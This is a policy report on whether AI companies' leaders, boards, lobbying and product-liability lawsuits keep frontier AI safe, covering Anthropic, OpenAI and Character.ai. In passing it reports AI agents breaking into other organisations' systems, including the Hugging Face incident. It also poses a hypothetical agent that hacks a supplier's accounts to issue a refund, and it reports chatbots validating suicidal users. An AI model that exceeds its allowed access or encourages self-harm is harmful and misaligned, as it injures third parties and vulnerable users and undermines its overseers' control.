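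The $200 million contract was worth little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. The loss of business from contractors could be much larger. The ruling bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department but not in their other work, and it does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. But a contractor might find it simpler to drop Claude than to keep two AI systems separate. Anthropic has not published a total for these losses, though *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company lists the dispute among the risks to its business.

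Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, after the government had acted against it. The penalty did not cripple the company, but this growth doesn't show that the dispute won customers, because Anthropic was already growing very fast and might have grown faster without the dispute. Some people may have switched to Claude because they admired Anthropic's stand, but the revenue figures don't separate them from other new customers.

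In this case a customer punished Anthropic for its restraint, and the courts have so far let one of the two penalties stand. Most customers could not have done the same. A bank that disliked Anthropic's terms could cancel its own contract, but could not order its suppliers to stop using Claude. The California ruling also suggests that the government was punishing Anthropic partly for its public statements, so the restrictions alone do not account for the whole loss. Anthropic was rich enough by then to absorb it, but in 2023 its annual revenue was $41 million, about a fifth of the contract's value.

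## How far leaders' intentions have held under commercial pressure

Anthropic kept its limits on military use of Claude even after the Defense Department punished the company for them, which is some evidence of principle. Many people, including some who admire the leaders of AI companies, still think the public should not depend on those leaders' principles.

### Why good intentions may be a weak safeguard

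James Madison argued in Federalist No. 51 (1788), an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, that each branch of government should have the means and the motive to resist the others, so that the system would work even when ambitious people ran it. "If men were angels," he wrote, "no government would be necessary." Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, makes a similar argument about AI companies. In July remarks quoted in Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), she doubts that anyone will deal with the coming risks without measures that "actually change the incentives that companies face".

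Outsiders cannot see what an executive intends. A chief executive who would give up a year's revenue to avoid a disaster can make the same speeches as one who only claims to be willing. Costly actions are better evidence of intent, but they may also be investments, because a reputation for caution can attract customers.

Leaders can also leave or lose their jobs. Suppose five developers all have careful leaders today, and each has a 10% chance per year of permanently replacing them with careless ones. The chance that all five still have careful leaders after five years is about 7%. If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, public safety depends on all five keeping careful leaders.

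Even if careful leaders stay, investors, staff and customers may move to faster, less careful companies, leaving those leaders in charge of a smaller share of the industry. In Gan's racing model, a developer that slowed down alone achieved only about a quarter of what a rule for all developers would.

People tend to believe what suits their interests, and a leader who considers their own company the most careful will conclude that the world is safer if it wins. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared what Google would do with advanced AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, started xAI in 2023 and said it would be safer than the others. They may each have been right about their rivals, but they also added three companies to the competition to build advanced AI.

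### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

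The policy did affect Anthropic's decisions. In May 2025, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give serious help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards the policy called for, including classifiers. These safeguards used computing power and led to some refused requests, but the policy didn't require a pause.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without the pledge. The company now makes no promise to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and some external review, and makes recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

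The main reason was competition. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI also describes a concern that a company that must stop whenever it finds a model too dangerous has a reason to conclude that the model is safe enough. A softer policy might lead to more honest assessments.

The argument about competition is serious, and the racing models support it, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. The biggest change since then was in how much money the company stood to lose by keeping its promise. Its revenue averaged about $3 million a month in 2023 and had reached roughly $750 million a month by the start of 2026. Sceptics would predict that a company would make a promise when keeping it costs little and withdraw it when keeping it becomes expensive, though a company that had simply learned from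 experience might do the same.

Opinions differ on whether Anthropic broke its word. The policy had always allowed for revision, and Anthropic had warned in it that it might relax its safeguards if rivals went ahead without comparable ones. But some critics recall employees describing the policy to them as a firm commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy a mistake. A new executive may sincerely disagree with a predecessor's promise, which is one reason promises by a company's leaders are less reliable than they appear.

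Nobody outside Anthropic could have forced it to keep the pledge. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

A firm's promise to slow down only when it is ahead may still be worth something, because it could start the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a lead, and rivals do not publish their progress on unreleased models. In August 2026, after discovering that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic also paused some risky training, although it no longer had a general pledge to do so.

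### Boards with the power to dismiss a chief executive

OpenAI's founders tried to protect its mission through the company's structure. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns and was controlled by the original nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to the mission and could dismiss the chief executive even if investors objected.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving few details. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion, though loyalty to Altman and anger at an unexplained decision may have mattered as much. Altman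 returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI concluded that the directors acted because they had lost trust in him, not because they were concerned about product safety or the pace of development. But the episode shows that a board's legal power may have little practical effect. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't keep the staff or computing power the company needed, and Microsoft could have acquired much of OpenAI's business by hiring its employees. Any board that stopped a profitable model would face the same threat.

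It also shows how hard it is to verify what a leader is doing. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Outsiders are unlikely to know more than directors did.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have given the for-profit company control of its own operations. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring, completed in October 2025, removed the cap on investors' returns. It gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company and let it keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general also obtained commitments that the directors would consider only the mission on safety and security questions, and that a committee of the nonprofit could halt a release. State officials therefore preserved a check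 that OpenAI's leaders had proposed to weaken. At first, though, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly have been supervising themselves.

Anthropic has a different structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors it could elect was to grow from one to a majority of the board as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. The trustees also receive advance notice of decisions that could greatly change the company.

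The trustees cannot order Anthropic to delay a model. If they thought a release too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them with people who agreed. Shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority votes for it. Only the company and certain long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms in court.

The trust is a better safeguard than a chief executive's conscience, because the trustees do not get richer when Anthropic releases a model sooner. But it has the same weakness as OpenAI's board in 2023, in that employees with valuable shares could leave for a rival if directors elected by the trust dismissed Dario Amodei for going too fast. The trust's design also would not stop those directors from dismissing him for going too slowly, because it relies on the trustees' judgement.

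### What the companies asked legislators for

Lobbying on liability bills is useful evidence because it requires a company to take a position on who should pay for harm. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). That spending would cover its cost if it raised their chance of avoiding a single $1 billion judgment by five percentage points.

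SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers test large models, had already divided the industry. Its most controversial provision, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, was liability for catastrophic harm. Silicon Valley opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

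In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have reduced developers' liability for "critical harms". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, defines these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol.

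The developer would write the protocol itself, and no one would have to check whether it was any good. The developer could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. It would not have to publish anything new for a new model unless it reasonably foresaw that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

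SB 3444 could have left a developer owing less for a larger harm. If a model hacked into bank accounts after a user told it to make money, and its developer had been careless but not reckless, the developer could have owed the whole sum for a $900 million theft but nothing for a $1.1 billion one. The shield would have mattered most for rich developers. A company with few assets already ignores most of a $50 billion loss because it couldn't pay it, but one with over $100 billion in cash has good reason to prevent such a loss, and the bill would have removed much of that reason.

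OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. PPC Land (2026) reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI also wanted to avoid inconsistent state rules. Anthropic opposed the bill. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), its head of state and local government relations called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and argued that transparency laws should also hold companies accountable. Weil told Munis that the bill would give developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little.

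Anthropic supported SB 3261 instead. That bill would have required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection and set up a system for reporting dangerous incidents. Munis reports that it would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

OpenAI changed its position in May. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) cites a Transformer report that Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate OpenAI did not support the liability shield. She said OpenAI had been silent about that provision and some people had mistaken this for approval. OpenAI then joined Anthropic in endorsing a stronger bill, SB 315.

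| Illinois bill | Main terms | Position of the companies | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Shields developers from liability for the worst harms if they publish safety reports and are not reckless | OpenAI backed it, then disavowed the shield. Anthropic opposed it | Returned to the Assignments Committee on 22 May without a recorded vote |
| SB 3261 | Requires safety and child protection plans and incident reports | Anthropic backed it | Had not passed the Senate by 15 May, a week before the deadline |
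| SB 315 | Requires safety frameworks, incident reports and yearly independent audits | Both backed it | The governor signed it on 6 July |

The dates for the first two bills come from the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) and FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 315 made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers.

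OpenAI's explanation is partly believable. In August 2025, its chief global affairs officer wrote to California's governor about recognising federal and international safety frameworks under state law (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). SB 3444 contained a provision of that kind, so OpenAI may have wanted the bill mainly to get uniform rules. But the liability shield came first in the bill's official summary, and OpenAI can hardly have missed it. At the least, the company was willing to accept the shield until people objected.

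Anthropic's opposition to the bill is better evidence of principle, because the liability shield would have protected Anthropic too. But Anthropic did not give up much. Even the bill's sponsor told Politico that sweeping relief from liability was highly unlikely to survive, and opposing it suited the reputation Anthropic sells to its customers.

### Anthropic's own draft bill

Anthropic has also written rules that it would like to be subject to. In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the bill reflected proposals the company had published in June.

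The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Mother Jones objects that this leaves out fraud and dangers to fewer people. The word "imminent" could also exclude large dangers. A judge might not call the 2% risk in the worked example imminent, even though the expected harm was $2 billion.

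Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the bill would have independent evaluators inspect developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To stop the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development or use.

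The restriction on other agencies would have helped Anthropic that summer. CNA reports that the government had forced the company in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Requiring a judge's order protects developers from arbitrary decisions, but it could also delay a response in an emergency.

The reported draft is narrower than the June plan. According to Quartz (2026), the June plan included a fourth category of catastrophic risk, AI that speeds up AI development itself, which is not among the three that Politico lists.

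The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic had annoyed White House officials in 2025 by lobbying against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Anthropic says states should keep their full authority unless there is a strong federal law, so its two positions are consistent if the draft counts as strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

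None of the three press accounts mentions protection from lawsuits. This distinguishes the draft from SB 3444 and suggests that Anthropic would accept government supervision without demanding immunity in exchange.

### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. CNA reports that he feared AI agents working together might seize the whole internet in the next six months to a year. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to using outside evaluators.

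Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right." Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. President Trump dismissed the calls as "negative forces". David Sacks, his AI adviser, replied that companies should stop pretending they needed a regulatory approval process that took precedence over product liability, according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*.

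Talking Points Memo welcomes the essay but mentions suspicions that the companies had overextended themselves financially or hoped to prevent stricter regulation. Those motives would matter less if the promises were binding. The firmest promise so far is to admit evaluators, which does not by itself slow any developer down. But as Fudenberg and Koh suggested, it could support restraint if the evaluators told rivals how far each developer had got.

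On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump described it as "morally binding". The accord is voluntary, and companies would face no legal penalty for breaking it.

The signatories still have some reason to comply, because a public breach would embarrass them and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that this administration can hurt developers it dislikes. But fear of the president protects the public only as long as he wants developers to be careful, and Trump promised on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI.

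### What can be said for good intentions

Leaders' intentions have sometimes held under commercial pressure. Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms at real cost. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused work in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it could have sold. These decisions mostly followed accidents or alarming test results, so they show that leaders will accept losses to avoid dangers they have seen, but they are weaker evidence of how leaders would respond to dangers nobody has seen yet.

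The Illinois bills also suggest that leaders matter. SB 3444 offered OpenAI and Anthropic the same legal protection, but OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Incentives alone do not easily explain that difference, unless Anthropic expected its reputation to be worth more than the protection. The disagreement also helped legislators, because OpenAI could not easily claim that the whole industry needed the protection while one of its main competitors called it unnecessary.

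Laws cannot settle every decision in advance. When an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, no statute could have helped them tell whether this was merely odd or the first sign of a break-in. Finding out depended on how curious the staff were and whether managers listened. A developer's employees make many such choices that no court will examine, and people who care about the outcome will probably make better ones. The law can help them by protecting those who report problems, as Anthropic's draft bill would.

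Companies can also help to pass rules they want, even out of self-interest. As the racing models showed, a developer can gain from a rule that slows its rivals as well as itself. In Illinois, the two companies endorsed an audit requirement, although legislators in New York had removed one from a similar bill after the industry objected.

The Illinois law, however, requires fairly little of developers. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 24 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer must follow its published safety framework from 2028, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The same rule would have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. The act gives people injured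 by a model no new right to sue, so they will have to rely on existing law.

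## What lawsuits and liability statutes have changed so far

Most American suits over injuries from AI concern chatbots that talked with people in distress. Families have brought these suits under product liability and negligence law, which courts developed long before chatbots existed. Two of the suits, against Character Technologies and OpenAI, followed the deaths of teenagers.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

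Character Technologies runs Character.ai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play celebrities, fictional characters or invented companions. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, came to feel he was in love with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), she alleged that the company neither told his parents nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

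Part of her case depended on whether an app is a product. American courts have usually refused to apply product liability to ideas. In 1991, for example, a federal appeals court ruled against two people who fell ill after relying on a published guide to wild mushrooms, reasoning that the information in a book is not a product. Character argued that its chatbots' words were speech, which the US Constitution protects.

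In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. She also declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbots' output was speech. Google remained a defendant because Garcia had plausibly alleged that it supplied a component of the product and helped Character.

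Conway's distinction is easy to apply to an age check but harder to apply to a model that tends to agree with whatever a distressed user says. That tendency comes from how the company trained the model, but it appears only in the model's words. Conway did not have to resolve this. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she decided only that Garcia could try to prove them.

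In early 2026, Character and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and those of families in several other states, without publishing the terms. RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) counts five settled cases. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges are free to disagree with it. Van der Merwe and colleagues had cited such settlements as a reason not to rely on courts alone.

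### Raine v. OpenAI

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. They claim that OpenAI designed the product defectively, failed to warn of its dangers, and was negligent.

In their complaint, Adam's parents allege that OpenAI squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, into about a week to launch before a rival product from Google. They also allege that OpenAI's own software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but didn't end the conversations. If they proved both allegations, a jury applying the Hand formula could compare the cost of a few more weeks of testing with the harm it might have prevented. Acting on the warnings that the software already produced would presumably have cost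 little.

In October 2025 the parents added a claim that OpenAI had knowingly relaxed its rules on how ChatGPT should handle talk of suicide. If they prove it, they may be able to recover punitive damages, which could greatly increase what OpenAI owes.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In a reply quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributes the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he tried to get around its safeguards.

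In California, a user's misuse is a complete defense to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. If the misuse was foreseeable, the jury can still reduce the damages by the user's share of the fault. Conversations about suicide are hard to call extraordinary given OpenAI's figures. In 2025 it reported that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.35 million people if ChatGPT had 900 million users. It also acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. But OpenAI published these facts after Adam's death, and a court would have to ask what the company knew, or should have known, while he was using the product. ChatGPT's repeated advice to seek help is better evidence for OpenAI, although it would count for less if ChatGPT also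 encouraged him.

The case remains unresolved. Hindustan Times, which surveyed the suits against OpenAI in late 2026, mentions neither a trial nor a settlement.

### When the victim is someone else

Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine used the products that their parents blame. So did a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly told her to reduce her epilepsy medication, and her parents have also sued OpenAI. In several other suits the victim was not the user, so the alleged harm is closer to the externality at the centre of the theory. The estate of a Connecticut woman sued after her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself, allegedly because ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. The widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT enabled the attack. A North Carolina man says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, though prosecutors dropped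 the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

These cases are at an early stage. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by Soelberg's estate. OpenAI had argued that this suit duplicated a state court suit over his mother's death. A state judge had combined that suit with a dozen others. The federal judge replied that ChatGPT might have encouraged self-harm without encouraging harm to others, or the reverse, but he did not decide whether it had done either.

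In the Florida case, OpenAI contends that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American law generally does not require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but there are exceptions. California has required therapists since the 1970s to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. People may make the same threats to a chatbot, but its developer has hundreds of millions of users and must rely on software to identify the dangerous ones.

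If courts accept OpenAI's argument, a developer could profit from a user whose conversations contained clear warnings and owe nothing to the people he attacked. If courts reject it, developers will have reason to report many harmless users to the police. A narrower duty to stop helping once a plan becomes apparent would avoid most of those false alarms, but juries would still have to decide when the plan became apparent.

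### Safety changes that followed the suits

Character and OpenAI changed their products soon after families sued them. The table also lists other pressure on them at the time.

| When | Suit | Safety change | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character and Google | Character announces tighter content limits for minors and a notice after an hour's use | National press coverage of Sewell's death |
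| December 2024 | Two families sue Character in Texas | Character announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls | The Texas attorney general opens an investigation |
| August to September 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI announces parental controls and launches them a month later | The Federal Trade Commission questions chatbot companies, and parents testify in the Senate |
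| September to November 2025 | Three more families sue Character | Character stops users under 18 from having open-ended chats | California passes a law on companion chatbots, and senators propose banning such chatbots for minors |

No court had ordered any of these changes. Character and OpenAI each announced measures on or about the day it was first sued, before it was clear how much losing in court would cost. Some of the work must have begun earlier, perhaps when the companies learned of a death or expected the press to report it. Publicity may therefore have mattered more than damages, as John Graham found in the car industry.

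New laws are a weaker explanation for the early changes. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots required reminders and a procedure for handling suicidal talk, but did not ban minors from open-ended chats, so Character went further than the law required. The proposed federal ban may have influenced the company. The effects of the laws and the suits are also hard to separate, because the suits prompted California's politicians to pass bills on chatbot safety, according to the Los Angeles Times. Another law, signed in September 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

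Character probably lost some business by restricting minors. About 2.1 million of its 21 million US accounts belonged to minors, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*, so the company restricted about a tenth of its US accounts while it was losing money. Teenagers may have spent less than adults, so the share of revenue lost could have been smaller. It is unknown whether the restrictions reduced self-harm, since some teenagers may have lied about their age or moved to another chatbot.

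The families could apply pressure more easily because they had transcripts of what the chatbots had written and knew which company ran each one. A person whose money disappears after a hacker uses an AI model may have no transcript and may not know which company's model was used. The suits are fair evidence that developers respond to visible harm to identifiable users, but much weaker evidence of how developers treat diffuse or hidden harm.

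### What a bankrupt developer can pay

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It estimated its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each and told the court it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Mint attributes the losses to the cost of computing and skilled staff, so the company might have failed even without the lawsuits.

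On 2 December, Character announced plans to sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash to Smirks and Pangs, a company backed by a venture fund, and to sell Disney a licence to its technology for $20 million. A judge still has to approve both sales, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The $44.7 million would cover about five months of the company's losses.

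Character wants to use the bankruptcy to settle all the legal claims against it together, including those from state governments and foreign regulators. A bankruptcy filing halts most private suits against a company and turns the plaintiffs into creditors. The costs of the case and any lenders with collateral are paid first. If $30 million were left after that, and injured families and other ordinary creditors had valid claims of $300 million, each would receive 10 cents on the dollar. Punitive damages usually rank even lower in a liquidation. This is a problem for Weil's plan to use them to charge companies for catastrophes that have not happened, because the charge would deter a solvent company but might bring in nothing from a failed one.

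Much of Character's value had left the company before the first family sued. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to license Character's technology and hired its founders, according to PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026). That is about 60 times what the two planned sales would raise. Character reportedly used much of the money to buy out its investors. The deal left the company that ran the risky product with few assets, which resembles the effect that worried Ringleb and Wiggins, though nothing suggests that the companies arranged it to avoid lawsuits.

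Conway's decision to keep Google in the case may therefore have mattered as much to the families as her ruling on products, because Google could pay even if Character could not. If Character went bankrupt, Google also couldn't easily use the bankruptcy to escape the families' claims. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in the bankruptcy of the drug company Purdue Pharma, that a reorganisation plan generally cannot release third parties from claims unless the claimants agree.

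Creditors also have no claim on a company's staff. Disney has agreed to hire at least 60 of Character's employees, most of its workforce, for total pay of about $60 million a year. Legal Reader reports that this annual pay is three times what Disney will pay for the licence. The technology and the people who built it can therefore keep earning money for another company while the injured wait for a share of the proceeds.

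Another valuable asset is the users' private conversations. Forty-two attorneys general objected to selling them, and pointed out that in some of them children discuss suicide or eating disorders with chatbots that posed as therapists. Smirks and Pangs has since agreed not to take the accounts or data of users under 18. Excluding data protects some users' privacy but may reduce what the company can raise to pay the users it harmed. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the attorneys general asked the judge to postpone the following week's hearing on the sales by seven days.

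### The Trump administration's preference for lawsuits

Officials in Washington have promoted liability as an alternative to new safety rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that "the best way to guarantee safety" was to make creators liable for what they build. He urged Congress not to give AI companies "a blank check on liability", which he said they were asking for.

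That accusation was only partly fair. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that Amodei's essay on slowing down had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. That sounds like permission for rivals to talk to each other rather than protection from victims' lawsuits. SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI had backed, is better evidence for Bessent's claim.

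A week later, Bessent applied his principle to the Hugging Face break-in. He told CNBC that OpenAI's management, not "a bunch of agents", was responsible for the incident, according to JawaPos' Indonesian report *Trump Tak Beri Perlindungan Hukum Pengembang AI* (2026). This was his view of who should answer for it, and no court had ruled on the question.

The administration had earlier sounded more worried about lawsuits. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) describes a March plan that cautioned Congress against "open-ended liability" and opposed any new federal body to make rules for AI. The liability warning appeared in a passage on prohibited content, so it does not directly contradict Bessent's position on dangerous agents, but a company seeking protection from lawsuits could still cite it.

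In October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, or face unspecified consequences. Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts doubt existing computer crime and product liability laws are strong enough for the government to do this.

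An editorial in DT Next also favours lawsuits, arguing that liability laws already exist and that they forced makers of cars, aeroplanes and tobacco to change their products. But it calls lawsuits an incomplete answer and wants Congress to license new models as well. The choice between lawsuits and licensing resembles the older dispute between Weil and van der Merwe and colleagues, except that Weil wants legislatures to strengthen liability and require insurance, while the administration mostly proposes to leave the law as it is. Under the administration's approach, victims would still face all the problems of proof and payment that Weil's reforms were meant to fix.

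### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Eastland points out that few precedents establish who owes damages when an AI agent causes harm, or how careful developers have to be. Suppose a wholesaler tells an agent to get a refund from a supplier. The agent breaks into the supplier's accounts, issues the refund itself and causes $2 million of damage. Neither the wholesaler nor the developer wanted the agent to do this.

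If a human employee had done it, the supplier could probably have recovered the money from the wholesaler, because employers usually have to pay for wrongs that employees commit while doing their jobs. Software is neither an employee nor a person who can commit a wrong. The main federal law against hacking is not much help either, since it generally covers people who *intentionally* enter a computer without permission. The supplier would therefore have to show that the wholesaler gave the agent too much access, that the developer built it carelessly, or both. A contract that makes the developer's customers responsible for what agents do might settle whether the developer or the wholesaler pays, but it would not bind the supplier, who never signed it.

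Economists usually want the loss to fall on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost, but a court that looks at one case at a time may pick the wrong party. Suppose the wholesaler could have prevented the break-in for $2,000 by limiting the agent's access, while the developer would have needed $4 million of better training. The wholesaler's fix costs less in this one case, but if 5,000 businesses use the same agent, limiting its access at all of them costs $10 million, and the developer could protect them all for less than half that. Holding only the wholesaler liable would give the developer no reason to improve the training unless its customers demanded it.

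The state bills that Weil worked on would make the developer pay. Without such a statute, a negligence case would depend on what a reasonable developer does, and practice is changing quickly. Courts treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, so OpenAI's decision to monitor its agents more closely after the Hugging Face break-in could make it harder for a rival that does not monitor its agents to claim that it was careful. Negligence liability can therefore spread a precaution once one developer has adopted it, but it does less for victims of accidents that no developer had yet learned to prevent.

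### California's retreat from legal protection

SB 813 originally offered developers immunity in exchange for safety, much like the safe harbour that Dean Ball proposed. The version analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) in April 2025 would have let a developer obtain civil immunity for harm from a model by having a private body certify the model. Legislators weakened this to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, under which a court would assume that a certified developer had been careful unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. They later removed the presumption too, as successive summaries of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

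Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's bill on independent AI auditors on 9 September 2026. If someone sues over harm from a model, a company's audit of the model under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the phrase is unclear, but that courts may count an audit in a company's favour. The final law left out the proposed immunity, and a developer could probably have offered an audit as evidence of care without the new law.

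Even this modest benefit is not yet available, as California has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for choosing the auditors, which the law calls independent verification organisations. Developers do not have to hire an auditor. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it by July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The bill also contained a clause under which a company would not be liable solely for failing to meet the new standards.

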